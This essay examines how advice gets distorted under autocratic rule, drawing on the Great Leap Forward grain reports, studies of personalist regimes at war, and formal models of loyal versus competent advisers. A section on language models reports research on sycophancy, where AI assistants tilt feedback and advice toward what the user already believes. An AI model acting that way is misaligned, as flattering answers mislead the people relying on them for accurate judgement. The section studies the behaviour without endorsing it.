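# AI advisers and distorted decisions at the top of autocracies

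## How advice reaches an autocrat and where it goes wrong

An autocracy is a state whose citizens cannot choose or remove their rulers through fair, competitive elections. Its ruler, like any head of government, sees little of the country firsthand and relies on ministers, officials and intelligence services for news of harvests, public opinion, the condition of the army and the plans of other states. Those people owe their posts, and sometimes their safety, to the ruler, so they have good reason to report what the ruler hopes to hear, which is known as the yes-man problem. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called the resulting ignorance the "dictator's dilemma". Putkaradze summarises it in *The Dictator's Dilemma* (2024) by saying that advisers flatter a dictator because the dictator is all-powerful, and that the dictator may want objective information but cannot get it.

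An autocracy's competence penalty is the loss in decision quality caused by the way its ruler gets advice. AI systems that read reports, answer questions and compare options offer rulers a new kind of adviser. Whether they would shrink the penalty or add to it depends on where advice goes wrong.

### The grain reports of the Great Leap Forward

In 1958 Mao Zedong, the leader of China's Communist Party, launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise the country rapidly and merge peasant farms into large communes. The Association for Asian Studies' *China's Great Leap Forward* puts the death toll of the famine that followed at about thirty million, roughly one in twenty Chinese. In *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*, the economists Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016) cite estimates from sixteen to thirty million and trace part of the disaster to false harvest figures.

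Local officials competed to report miraculous yields, which they called "sputniks" after the Soviet satellite. On 8 June 1958 a commune in Henan province claimed a wheat harvest equivalent to about 15 tons per hectare. By 5 September officials in Guangdong were claiming about 450 tons of rice per hectare. Fan and colleagues compare 22 provinces' reported output for that year with their real output. All 22 had exaggerated. Jilin overstated its output by 13.4%, Sichuan by 100%, and Shandong by 307.8%, reporting about four times what it had grown.

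The central government acted on these numbers. Its leaders worried about what to do with the surplus grain, and Mao proposed sowing less of it. The area under grain fell from 128 million hectares in 1958 to 116 million in 1959. Net grain exports reached 4.16 million tons in 1959, the highest of the 1950s and 1960s, even though the harvest fell by 15% that year. The economists estimate that about four million people died of the famine in 1959 and ten million in 1960.

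Fan and colleagues inferred what Mao and the provincial leaders knew at the time from what each did with grain. Beijing decided how much grain left each province. Provincial officials decided how much of the grain they had collected to sell back to hungry villages, and after 1958 Beijing largely did not see those figures. Using records from 1954 to 1966, the economists found that provinces with worse famine were selling more grain back to their peasants by 1959 at the latest, but Beijing did not start to spare the worst-hit provinces until 1961. This suggests that provincial officials knew about the famine roughly two years before Beijing responded to it. The grain records alone cannot rule out that Beijing knew earlier and chose to do nothing.

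### The four stages of advice

Advice becomes policy in four stages: someone chooses the adviser, the adviser reports upward, the ruler reads the report, and the ruler decides. In the Great Leap Forward, each stage went wrong or may have.

Mao had spent early 1958 settling who would advise him. At party conferences he attacked Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun, who ran economic planning and had argued for a slower pace, until both confessed to mistakes. Pan Fusheng, the cautious leader of Henan, lost his post, while Mao promoted Ke Qingshi, a strong supporter. A ruler who picks advisers this way has fewer people able or willing to notice that a plan is failing. The choice can still make sense for the ruler, since able subordinates are more dangerous to him than weak ones. Political scientists call this the loyalty-competence trade-off, and several have built formal models of it.

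The failure at the reporting stage is the best documented. Officials had careers to protect, and Beijing had almost no means of checking their reports. The state had closed the private grain markets, so rising prices could not signal a shortage. Newspapers celebrated the sputniks, and local officials staged the inspection tours on which national leaders relied. Xue Muqiao, a former director of the National Bureau of Statistics, had advised his provincial directors to report whatever figures would please their provincial leaders and keep the real ones in case the central government later asked for them, so provincial offices held at least some accurate figures.

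Once an official has started to exaggerate, stopping is difficult. Putkaradze, a mathematician, builds a model of autocratic decline on this point. Let *v* be the gap between the real state of the country and the ruler's plan, and let *e* be the part of that gap which advisers hide. The ruler sees only *v* − *e* and corrects course in proportion to it, while random shocks such as bad weather keep pushing the country off the plan:

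d*v* = α(*e* − *v*) d*t* + σ d*W*

Here α is the strength of the ruler's corrections and σ d*W* represents the shocks. Suppose the harvest is ten million tons short (*v* = −10). If the advisers hide nothing (*e* = 0), the ruler sees the whole shortfall and acts on it. If they hide all of it (*e* = −10), the ruler thinks the plan has been fulfilled and corrects nothing. An adviser who then started telling the truth would make the harvest appear to collapse overnight, and would have to admit the earlier lie or take the blame for a sudden failure. Putkaradze therefore assumes that deception can grow but not shrink. Under that assumption, the ruler controls events well for a few months to a year, and then conditions deteriorate over many years while the ruler still believes they are tolerable. Much of this result comes from the assumption. When Putkaradze relaxes it, so that a careful adviser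 can withdraw a small lie under cover of ordinary fluctuations, the system becomes more stable.

Mao did not entirely believe what his advisers reported. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice-premier in charge of agriculture, sent him an estimate of the national harvest that explicitly allowed for local exaggeration. Tan put the harvest at 425 million tons and guaranteed at least 375 million. A later recalculation gave 200 million. In a model by the economist Canice Prendergast, which Fan and colleagues discuss, a rational superior knows that subordinates shade their reports and discounts them accordingly. The superior learns less than from an honest report, but the flattery does not push decisions consistently in one direction. China's leaders knew that they should discount reports but did so far too little, which Fan and colleagues attribute to wishful thinking and groupthink, a cohesive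 group's suppression of doubt for the sake of agreement.

Mao also received a true report and rejected it. At a party meeting at Lushan in 1959, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote him a letter criticising the campaign and the widespread false reporting of yields, though it did not mention famine. Mao purged him, which made later reports worse because officials across the country saw what had happened to Peng and kept reporting high harvests.

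Finally, a ruler may understand the situation and still decide badly. Some writers on the famine believe that Mao knew how many people were dying and accepted the deaths for the sake of the campaign. Fan and colleagues reject this because peasants were the party's base of support, mass death threatened Mao's own position, and he reversed most of his policies in 1961, after sending even his bodyguards to their home villages to find out what was happening. These are good reasons to doubt that Mao grasped the scale of the famine in 1959, but the central government did receive some accurate information and did too little in response. A few reports of grain shortage reached Beijing that year. The central government told local officials to solve the problem themselves, and some months later they reported that it was under control. In 1960, when some provinces admitted to modest falls in output,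 Beijing lowered its demands for grain but sent no relief.

### Personalist regimes and other autocracies

How badly these stages fail depends partly on whether anyone around the ruler can safely disagree. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) provides a widely used classification of 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010, based on who controls policy, the selection of leaders and the security apparatus. In a dominant-party regime, a ruling party controls them, and in a monarchy, a royal family does. In a military regime, the officer corps controls them as an institution, so the general at the top is partly accountable to other generals.

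In a personalist regime, one person controls policy and appointments, and no party, army or council can check that person. Such a ruler may well keep a party, as long as it has no independent control, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021), a research institute in Washington. Geddes and colleagues class even a military strongman as personalist if he dominates his fellow officers. They judge this by facts such as who runs the security services and whether he has had other officers killed or jailed. By their count, the personalist share of autocracies rose steadily after 1946 and rivalled the share under party rule by 2010.

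A party secretary or general with his own power base can contradict the ruler and keep his job, but nobody has that protection under personalist rule. Losing power is also more dangerous for a personalist ruler. Geddes and colleagues found that 69% of personalist leaders who lost power went into exile, were imprisoned or were killed, compared with 37% of leaders of dominant-party regimes. That danger gives a personalist ruler a strong motive to value loyalty over skill in subordinates.

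An autocrat's freedom to act can change from year to year while the type of regime stays the same, as it did in Mao's China. Mao governed through a large and disciplined party, yet from 1958 nobody in it could restrain him. After the famine, the party regained some ability to do so. Criticism of Mao peaked at a meeting of seven thousand officials in 1962, and his deputy, Liu Shaoqi, largely sidelined him until Mao launched the Cultural Revolution in 1966.

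### Language models, sycophancy and ideological tuning

The AI systems most likely to act as advisers are language models, which developers train on very large amounts of text to produce and analyse language. Developers first split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They then hide some of the tokens and adjust the numbers inside the model until it predicts the missing ones well. *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* points out that the name "language model" is no longer quite accurate, since the same method works on images and sound. After this first stage of training, a model can continue almost any kind of text, in whatever style and with whatever opinions its training data make likely.

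A second round of training turns the model into an assistant. Developers may show it examples of good answers, or reward it when a program can confirm that an answer is correct, as with a sum. They may also have people compare pairs of answers and then train the model to produce the kind people preferred, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. This training changes the substance of a model's answers as well as their tone. Two models that learned from the same text can give different accounts of the same event, or one may refuse to discuss it.

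Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. In an early test, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), researchers asked AI assistants for feedback on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions, sometimes adding what the user thought of the piece. The feedback shifted towards the user's opinion even though the piece was the same. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) compares training on human approval to the incentives at the court of China's Qin dynasty. It describes a hypothetical policymaker who asks an AI whether a favoured strategy will work and gets a confirmation that looks objective because the counter-evidence is missing. The comparison fits the result better than the cause, since a courtier fears a particular ruler, whereas a model's flattery comes from training on the approval of other people. Flattering content also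 does not always lead to worse choices. In the experiments of *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), a chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's initial leaning, but people who had started with opposite leanings ended up, on average, closer together after using it.

Ideological tuning is training or filtering that makes a model's answers conform to an official political line. Developers can do it by removing forbidden material from the training text, by rewarding orthodox answers in the second round of training, or by placing a filter between the model and its user. Unlike a sycophantic model, which adapts its answers to each user's beliefs, an ideologically tuned model gives everyone the official answer, including the ruler, unless somebody builds the ruler a separate version. False source material can do similar damage without tuning. A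 model that had learned about Chinese farming from the newspapers of 1958 would have treated the inflated sputnik harvests as fact. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) makes a similar argument about an earlier generation of machine learning.

### Two expectations of a machine adviser

Optimists expect that an AI adviser can report a failed harvest that a provincial secretary would hide, because it has no career to protect and no family to worry about. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, the political scientist Gunitsky (2026) makes a related argument that replacing officials with AI could free autocrats from the trade-off between loyalty and competence, but would make them dependent on a few engineers.

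Pessimists expect an AI adviser to learn to please the ruler or to repeat the regime's fictions. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, model an AI whose objective includes both accuracy and how its user feels. They find that it tilts its advice towards what the user would like to believe. Users who understand this can correct for the tilt but still learn less, because the AI's messages respond less to the facts.

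Both expectations can be right about the same ruler, because they concern different stages of advice. If Mao had had a system that estimated harvests from satellite photographs, it would have bypassed the county and provincial officials and avoided much of the distortion at the reporting stage. Mao could still have dismissed its estimate as he dismissed Peng's letter, or put the engineers who ran it under an enthusiast like Ke Qingshi. An assistant that persuaded him to discount the reports more heavily would have helped at the reading stage, but it would have had only the provinces' figures to work from. Whether AI would cure or worsen an autocrat's ignorance therefore depends on the stage at which it enters and what happens to its advice afterwards.

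## Whether personalist dictators start and lose more wars

If fear and flattery keep rulers from hearing the truth, some of the damage should appear in foreign policy. A government that misjudges an enemy can start a war and lose it, and it is usually easier to establish who lost a war than how good the advice was beforehand. Personalist regimes, in which nobody can safely contradict the ruler, should then start and lose more wars than other autocracies.

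In the article *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012) and the book *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), the political scientist Jessica Weeks found that personalist regimes start more conflicts and lose more of their wars. Reiter, Downes and colleagues (2016) debated the book with her in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 7*. It is much harder to establish whether bad advice explains the pattern Weeks found.

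### Weeks's comparison

Drawing on an earlier data set by Barbara Geddes, Weeks sorted autocracies by whether a group of insiders can remove the leader and whether the people who matter are civilians or military officers. Two of the four resulting types, bosses and strongmen, are personalist.

| Type | Who can remove the leader | Starts disputes, compared with democracies | Loses wars, compared with democracies | Example |
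|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Civilian insiders | No difference | No difference | China after 1976 |
| Junta | Military officers | More often | No significant difference | Argentina, 1982 |
| Boss (civilian ruler) | Nobody | More often | More often | Stalin's Soviet Union |
| Strongman (military ruler) | Nobody | More often | More often | Nasser's Egypt |

The disputes are "militarized interstate disputes", in which one state threatens or uses force against another. Weeks took every ordered pair of states in each year from 1946 to 1999 and checked whether the first started a dispute with the second. Argentina and Britain in 1982 are therefore two observations, one for each possible initiator. Using pairs let her account for factors the two countries share, such as the distance between them. Because wars are much rarer than disputes, she extended the data on victories and defeats back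 to the interwar years.

Radtke's *War is Bad Advice*, a presentation of doctoral research, lists four studies from 2003 to 2014 that identify personalist dictatorships as likely to start conflicts, though Weeks wrote or co-wrote two of them. A review of thirty years of research for the Westminster Foundation for Democracy (2026), a British body that promotes democracy, concluded that democracies are less likely to go to war. Weeks's results suggest that this depends on the type of autocracy they are compared with, since machines were no more warlike than democracies.

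### Few wars and disputed labels

The size of the gap in lost wars depends on a few cases. Weeks counted eight wars fought by juntas and scored three as defeats. Juntas therefore lost more often than democracies and machines but less often than personalist regimes. But four of the eight were Japanese wars of the 1930s and 1940s, and she scored the Pacific War as a defeat and the other three as draws. Alex Weisiger, one of the reviewers, pointed out that a scholar could reasonably score two of those draws as defeats, which would give juntas five defeats in eight wars, or treat all four wars as one long lost war, which would give them three defeats in five.

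Weisiger judged that either change would make juntas look about as unsuccessful as personalist regimes. As a rough comparison, democracies and machines lost fewer than three wars in eight, while personalist regimes lost perhaps three in five. There were so few wars that these figures, especially the one for personalist regimes, could be far off.

The labels are also open to dispute. Weeks classed Japan as a machine in 1931 and a junta by 1937, although its prime minister in 1937 was a civilian. Alexander Downes objected that the structure of the regime had not changed between those years. Since 1889 the army and the navy could each topple a cabinet by withdrawing its own minister, and in 1931 the army started a war in Manchuria against the prime minister's orders. Weeks answered that she had looked at who could remove the leader. By 1937 officers had assassinated one prime minister and attempted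 a coup, so civilian leaders knew they needed the army's support. She agreed that the 1889 rule showed how hard it is to sort regimes into four types.

Egypt's defeat by Israel in 1967 is a more serious problem for the theory. Weeks counted Gamal Abdel Nasser as a strongman whom nobody could check. Downes, drawing on work by the political scientist Risa Brooks, described him as struggling for power with his own military chief, Abdel Hakim Amer. Amer controlled the intelligence agencies, which were so busy spying on Nasser and his allies that they learned little about the Israeli military. Amer sent troops into the Sinai without consulting Nasser, and officers had misled Nasser about the army's readiness. If this account is right, Nasser was badly informed because he had a powerful rival. Brooks argues more generally that states assess their situation least accurately when political and military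 leaders share power and want different things, so a check on the ruler can itself leave him worse informed. Weeks agreed that the case was hard to code and left it to specialists on Egypt.

Many autocracies fall outside the four types. Weisiger counts 4,974 country-years (one country in one year) of autocratic rule, of which the four types cover 2,053, or 41%. New and unstable regimes account for another 1,475. The remaining 1,446 belong to stable autocracies that Geddes left out, most of them monarchies. Some monarchies could plausibly count as machines, since a king's relatives can depose him, as happened in Qatar in 1995. It is not clear in advance whether adding the omitted autocracies would strengthen or weaken Weeks's result.

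Weisiger also considered whether communism could explain why machine regimes are cautious. Over 60% of the machine country-years came from communist states, whose leaders may have avoided risky wars because they believed history was on their side. But his preliminary analysis suggested that the non-communist machines, such as Mexico under its long-ruling party, mainly drove the result.

### Mistakes and knowing gambles

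Suppose that Weeks's figures are right. A ruler who starts wars and loses them may have believed false reports, or he may have known the odds and not minded them. Let *B* be what he gains from victory, *L* what defeat costs him personally, and *p* the chance of winning. War is worth it to him if

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*L*, or equivalently *p* > *L* / (*B* + *L*)

A list of wars started and lost can't distinguish a ruler who was misinformed from one who had little to lose from defeat. For example, two leaders might each value victory at 10. The first would be thrown out by his colleagues after a defeat and lose 10, so he needs a better than even chance of winning. The second would keep his post and lose only 2, so he needs a chance of just over one in six. If each faces an enemy he can beat one time in five, the secure ruler attacks with perfectly accurate information, while the insecure one attacks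 only if his advisers have convinced him that his chances are better than even. Both can expect to lose four such wars out of five.

Weeks's theory allows for both. She assumes leaders weigh the benefits of winning, the costs of fighting, the costs of defeat and the chance of victory. Bad advice could distort any of these estimates, but a ruler can also be indifferent to casualties or safe from punishment even if no one has misled him. Hein Goemans, another reviewer, objected that all four considerations change together across regime types, so her case studies cannot show which of them drives the decision.

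Her own figures give some support to the gambling explanation. Personalist leaders were far more likely than others to stay in office after losing a war. This is compatible with the finding by Geddes and colleagues that losing power usually ends badly for personalist leaders, because that finding covers only leaders who fall, for any reason, and not how often defeat brings them down. A ruler who already expects to fall has a different motive to gamble. Goemans and Giacomo Chiozza argue that he may rationally choose a war he will probably lose, since victory could save him and defeat can hardly make his fate worse.

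The leader's personality also complicates the comparison. *Strongmen and Straw Men* argues that personalist regimes tend to bring to power people who are readier to use force. Someone willing to seize a state and eliminate every rival may be just as willing to invade a neighbour, however good his advisers are. Still, advisers seem to have some influence of their own. *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making* (Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, 2024) found that advisers' dispositions shape foreign policy even after accounting for the leader's. This is evidence that leaders listen to their advisers, but it does not show that what advisers tell them is accurate.

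Telling a mistake from a gamble requires evidence of what the ruler expected before the war. A ruler who privately predicted an easy victory was mistaken, while one who acknowledged the danger and went ahead was gambling. Such evidence is rare while a regime is in power, which is one reason the records captured in Iraq after 2003 matter so much.

### The Falklands decision of 1982

In April 1982 Argentina's military junta seized the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic that Argentina claims as the Malvinas. Britain sent a fleet and retook them in June. The power of the junta's head, General Leopoldo Galtieri, was limited because he depended on his fellow commanders, above all the head of the navy, Admiral Jorge Anaya, who had backed him on condition that he act on the islands.

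Weeks attributes the decision to the officers' military outlook. They were pessimistic about diplomacy and judged Britain's resolve by the forces it kept nearby. She argues that civilians would have paid more attention to British domestic politics and would probably have taken the dispute to the United Nations, where many members supported decolonisation.

Weisiger thinks the junta's reasoning was better than that. In secret talks, British officials had said they would give up the islands if the inhabitants agreed, and had shown impatience with the islanders for refusing. To retake the islands, Britain would have to land troops thousands of miles from home without a local base. It was reasonable, though wrong, to expect Britain to accept a bloodless seizure. He also notes that the same junta went along with a diplomatic process in its dispute with Chile over the Beagle Channel, which is odd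 if officers simply prefer force.

Goemans argues that Galtieri invaded the Falklands because he feared that Anaya would overthrow him if he did nothing. Of 121 South American leaders who lost office between 1945 and 1982, about 38% lost it irregularly, for instance in a coup, and three-quarters of those suffered exile, prison or death. Weeks replied that the ousted heads of juntas like Argentina's had usually escaped severe punishment. Galtieri did go to prison, but only after democracy returned, and for the invasion. Weeks also found that members of the junta had favoured taking the islands before they came to power, and found no sign that Galtieri thought the operation hopeless.

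On this evidence the junta was mistaken rather than desperate. Its members seem to have expected to keep the islands, and pressure from Anaya could have hurried Galtieri without changing that belief. None of the three scholars traces the error to subordinates who hid bad news. The junta misread real signals from London, so the failure came at the stage where rulers interpret what they are told. Galtieri's colleagues had the power to stop him, but such power prevents a blunder only if the people who hold it disagree with the ruler, and Anaya was pressing for the invasion.

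### Institutions that carry advice

Personalist regimes may also lose wars because their armies are weak. Rulers who fear a coup often promote loyal officers over able ones, split the forces into rival units and restrict realistic training. This could explain many defeats without any failure of advice, but a ruler who knows that his army is weak ought to start fewer wars. In the introduction to *Bureaucracies at War* (2024), the political scientist Tyler Jost suggests that measures against coups also keep rulers from learning how weak their armies are.

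Jost's book comes closer than Weeks's to testing the effect of advice itself. He compiled data on how governments in 152 countries organised advice from diplomats, soldiers and intelligence officers between 1946 and 2015, and compared how well their leaders did in international crises. States fell short of their goals in more than half of the crises they started after the Second World War.

In Jost's account, governments differ mainly in how information travels. In an integrated system, officials can reach the leader and can also see and challenge what other agencies report. India moved towards this model in the late 1990s, when it set up a National Security Council. Pakistan's system in the same decade was siloed, meaning officials briefed the prime minister but had few ways to check one another's claims. In a fragmented system, the leader keeps the agencies at a distance, and they lose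 the incentive to gather information that nobody will use. Jost also describes a rare dictatorial type.

In Jost's comparison, leaders with integrated institutions achieved their goals in crises more often than leaders without them. Mastro (2025), in *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, considers the main statistical contribution of Jost's book to be the finding that institutional design predicts crisis decisions better than regime type does. The comparison includes democracies, so it does not isolate the harm done by personalist rule. It suggests, though, that part of that harm comes from institutional arrangements that a democracy can also have and that some autocracies avoid.

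The case studies show how this happens. In 1961 India's elected prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, began placing outposts on disputed land along the Chinese border, expecting that China would not retaliate. His defence advisers, whom he had given little say, feared that the posts could not be held. India and China went to war in 1962. In 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, approved an incursion at Kargil in Kashmir without expecting a strong diplomatic reaction abroad. Pakistani diplomats did expect one, but under Pakistan's system Sharif had no good way to test the army's advice against theirs.

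Jost's *The Institutional Origins of Miscalculation in China's International Crises* compares two crises under Mao, a feared invasion from Taiwan in 1962 and the border conflict with the Soviet Union in 1969. In 1962 Mao still allowed wide consultation. By 1969 he had cut himself off from his officials, and he ordered an ambush of Soviet troops, believing it would make Moscow ease the tension. Chinese diplomats privately doubted that the Soviet threat was so severe. Mao's personality alone cannot explain the difference, since he ruled during both crises. But his power had changed along with the institutions, since the party could still restrain him somewhat in 1962 but not in 1969. The contrast therefore fits Weeks's explanation as well as Jost's.

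The years after Mao's death separate the two explanations better, and suggest that colleagues who can remove a leader may restrain him without making him better informed. Weeks classifies China after 1976 as a machine, a regime whose leaders answer to other civilians. But Jost finds that its institutions stayed fragmented or siloed, and he blames them for misjudgements in the 1979 war with Vietnam and in the 2001 crisis over a collision between an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter. Similarly, Weeks uses the Soviet Union under Nikita Khrushchev as an example of consultation in a machine, but Jost notes that for much of that period neither the foreign ministry nor the KGB had a seat on the main advisory bodies.

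Mastro doubts that officials always had the necessary information to pass on. Jost's case studies are designed to show that they already had information that could have prevented the mistake. But officials often disagree and work from incomplete evidence, so the correct warning may stand out only in hindsight. Leaders also dismiss accurate reports that contradict what they already believe. Better channels for passing on information would have helped Sharif, who lacked a second opinion, more than a leader who had one and ignored it.

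Another difficulty is that leaders choose these institutions themselves. Jost argues that well-informed officials who talk to one another can also embarrass or remove a leader, so leaders who fear their officials tend to keep them apart or shut them out. The same fear could push a ruler towards a risky war, as Goemans believes it did in Argentina. Some of the poor record of siloed and fragmented governments may therefore come from their rulers' insecurity rather than from how those governments are organised.

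## Why rulers choose loyal advisers over competent ones

*Dictators and their Viziers* (Egorov and Sonin, 2011) uses a formal model to explain why a rational ruler might prefer a mediocre deputy. A vizier was a sultan's chief minister, and in the model plotters may try to win him over. An able vizier is better at telling which plotters are likely to succeed, which makes him more dangerous to the ruler. A mediocre one cannot tell, so he has more to fear from changing sides. The ruler cannot rely on threats to keep an able vizier loyal, because he can punish treason only if he survives it. Weak and vulnerable rulers therefore give up competence to get loyalty.

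Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, extend the argument to a ruler's whole career and add repression. Their theory covers many kinds of disastrous decisions in autocracies, including Mao's Great Leap Forward. They call a regime in which repression and bad decisions reinforce each other a "degenerate autocracy". The adviser in this model is human, unlike the one in their separate 2026 model of AI advice.

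### How a better adviser can be more dangerous

In each period of Egorov and Sonin's model, a ruler may face a challenger. She is vulnerable with probability *q* but does not know whether she is. She can choose a safe policy, which always keeps her in power but lowers her utility by *C*, or a risky policy, which avoids that loss but removes her from power if she is vulnerable.

To find out, she appoints an adviser and chooses his competence, θ. He receives a signal of danger or safety that is correct with probability θ, which ranges from ½ (a coin toss) to 1 (always right). She then hears his report and acts on it.

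The adviser has ties to the opposition. If the ruler falls, her successor gives him a reward *R*. The ruler knows the probability distribution of *R* but not its value for this adviser. If she survives, she learns what signal he received, and either pays him a wage *w* for an honest report or imposes a punishment π for a lie.

An adviser who sees no danger gains nothing by lying. One who sees danger can report it, in which case the ruler plays safe, survives and pays him *w*. He can also tell her that all is well. If the danger is real, she then falls and he collects *R*. If his signal was a false alarm, she survives and punishes him. Once he has seen a signal of danger, the chance that the danger is real is

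*q*θ / (*q*θ + (1 − *q*)(1 − θ))

Lying pays if *R* times this chance, minus π times the chance of a false alarm, is more than *w*. Rearranging gives the threshold above which he betrays her:

*R*∗ = *w* + ((1 − *q*)(1 − θ) / (*q*θ)) (*w* + π)

Everything after the first *w* compensates the adviser for the risk that the alarm is false. That risk shrinks as θ rises. At θ = 1, the adviser is certain that the ruler is vulnerable, and any reward larger than his wage is enough to bribe him.

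Let *F*(*R*∗) be the probability that the reward is at or below the threshold. An adviser who sees danger then lies with probability 1 − *F*(*R*∗), and the probability that a challenged ruler falls is

*p* = *q*θ(1 − *F*(*R*∗)) + *q*(1 − θ)

The part *q*θ(1 − *F*(*R*∗)) covers dangers that the adviser sees and hides, while *q*(1 − θ) covers dangers that he misses.

Made-up numbers, not Egorov and Sonin's, illustrate the trade-off. Let *q* = 0.3 and *w* = π = 1, and let *R* follow an exponential distribution with mean 2, so small rewards are more common than large ones. The chance that *R* exceeds any amount *x* is e^(−*x*/2). For θ = 0.9, the threshold is 1 + (0.07/0.27) × 2 = 1.52. The reward exceeds this 46.8% of the time, so *p* = 0.27 × 0.468 + 0.03, or 15.6%. "Needless caution" in the table is the chance that the ruler chooses the safe policy when she is not vulnerable.

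| Competence θ | Threshold *R*∗ | Falls because adviser misses danger | Falls because adviser lies | Total chance of falling | Needless caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4.11 | 12.0% | 2.3% | 14.3% | 24.4% |
| 0.71 | 2.91 | 8.7% | 5.0% | 13.7% | 15.6% |
| 0.9 | 1.52 | 3.0% | 12.6% | 15.6% | 3.7% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0% | 18.2% | 18.2% | 0% |

When the weakest of these advisers sees danger, he is right only 39% of the time, so he needs a large reward to gamble on the ruler's fall. An adviser with θ = 0.9 is right 79% of the time. A perfectly informed adviser is always right, which makes him the most dangerous of the four. If the opposition had no way to reward an adviser, as might be true of an AI system, the ruler's only remaining risk would be the dangers the adviser missed.

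The ruler is safest with an adviser whose competence is about θ = 0.71. A weaker adviser misses too much, while a more competent one puts her in more danger. She might accept some of that extra danger because a more competent adviser also spares her many unnecessary safe policies.

### How repression raises the stakes

How much danger she accepts depends on what she would lose. Let *U* be the value to her of winning the struggle for power, *V* the value of losing it, and *r* the probability that she ends up choosing the safe policy. She picks θ to make the following as large as possible:

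(1 − *p*)*U* + *pV* − *rC*

A ruler's stakes are the gap *U* − *V*. As the gap widens, she gives more weight to *p* and less to the cost of caution, so she chooses a less competent adviser. In the example with *C* = 1, her best choice of θ falls from about 0.89 to about 0.84 as the stakes rise from 3.5 to 5.

Repression widens the gap. After each struggle, the winner decides whether to execute the loser. If she spares him, she will face a challenger in the next period. If she executes him, a challenger appears then only with probability μ below 1, but she permanently acquires a reputation for killing rivals. Anyone who later defeats her will expect to be killed if she returns to power, and will kill her first. Losing power would now mean death instead of time in opposition, so *V* drops and she turns to weaker advisers. She also executes every later opponent, because her reputation can get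 no worse.

Rulers have less to fear from losing power if they expect the winner to spare them, and in the model this lets them risk appointing competent advisers. Of Mexico's 54 leaders in the nineteenth century, Egorov and Sonin count 17 who held the office more than once, and General Santa Anna returned to it at least five times.

There is always an equilibrium in which every winner executes the loser, because a ruler who expects to be executed whatever she does gains nothing from mercy. For some parameter values, there is also an equilibrium without repression. It is easier to sustain when execution is a worse fate and when repression does less to prevent challenges. Advisers in this equilibrium are at least as competent as those in the repressive equilibria.

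A council weakens the trade-off between loyalty and competence. When a ruler has two advisers instead of one, each is less sure that his lie will bring her down, so he needs a larger reward to betray her. She can then appoint more competent advisers and combine what they know. Higher stakes still lead her to choose less competent ones.

### Betrayal, flattery and honest mistakes

Egorov and Sonin's formula for *p* implies that a repressive ruler accepts a weaker adviser because he makes her safer, which contradicts their conclusion that such advisers ultimately make a fatal policy mistake more likely. In the example, when the stakes rise from 3.5 to 5, her chance of falling in a struggle drops from 15.4% to 14.6%, while needless caution rises from 4.2% to 6.8%. Other numbers would change the results in the same direction, because a ruler who cares more about survival and can freely choose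 her adviser will never choose one who leaves her in more danger. The equations therefore predict that frightened rulers will be too cautious, which poorly fits Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union or Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait.

The paper's verbal argument fits these cases better. Egorov and Sonin write that the disasters they have in mind "do not come from treason" but from inner circles that failed to warn the ruler. A ruler who picks an adviser for his loyalty in a crisis must also rely on his poor judgement about everything else, including matters on which nobody is tempted to betray her. When advisers are honest, the chance that a danger exists and goes unnoticed is *q*(1 − θ), which rises from 3.3% to 4.8% as the stakes increase in the example. This is a reasonable account of how a loyal inner circle could lead a ruler into a disastrous war, but the formal results do not establish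 it.

The model leaves out flattery. It assumes that an honest warning earns the adviser his full wage and that the ruler always follows it, but Mao purged Peng Dehuai after Peng gave him an honest warning at Lushan. The officials who inflated the 1958 harvest figures were protecting their careers under Mao, not hoping for a reward from his rivals, and some provincial offices had kept the real figures. Cleverer officials with the same fears would have sent Beijing the same reports. The model also doesn't cover errors that the ruler and his advisers share, such as the Argentine junta's belief that Britain would let the Falklands go. It explains why a ruler might appoint people who cannot see a danger, but not why advisers who see one are afraid to report it, or why a ruler and his advisers all make the same mistake.

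### Evidence from appointments

Nobody records the rewards that plotters offer to ministers, so researchers test the trade-off indirectly, by studying who gets appointed and when. *How the Party Commands the Gun* (Mattingly, 2022) uses data on more than 10,000 appointments of over 1,200 officers in China's army after Mao. The share of generals on the party's Central Committee with career ties to a top leader rose from 21% to 39% around the mass protests and elite splits of 1987 and 1989 and the fall of the politician Bo Xilai in 2012. When tension over Taiwan grew from the late 1990s, the share with combat experience rose from 6% to 23%, and leaders put less emphasis on factional ties. These changes fit the theory if ties indicate loyalty and combat experience indicates competence. But a general can have both, and Mattingly finds that leaders usually try to promote both kinds of officer.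 The comparison also covers only a few threatening periods.

China's current leader, Xi Jinping, chose loyalists and has still purged some of them. China Leadership Monitor counts 30 of the 376 full and alternate members of the 2022 Central Committee purged by October 2025, including 14 generals. That is 8%, compared with 4.8% in the first three years of the committee chosen in 2012. It attributes the purges to Xi's failure to secure his followers' loyalty. An essay in the Journal of Democracy argues instead that Xi purges officials regardless of loyalty or competence, to show that he can dispose of anyone. If so, the theory that rulers give up competence to get loyalty doesn't fully explain his motives.

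Scharpf and Gläßel's *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations* measures ability more directly, using evidence from the Argentine dictatorship of 1976–83. It traces all 4,287 army officers who graduated from the military academy between 1947 and 1975. Of these, 152 served in Intelligence Battalion 601, the secret police unit at the centre of the regime's kidnappings and murders. An otherwise average infantry officer who finished at the top of his class had a 2.5% chance of serving there, compared with 9% for one who finished at the bottom.

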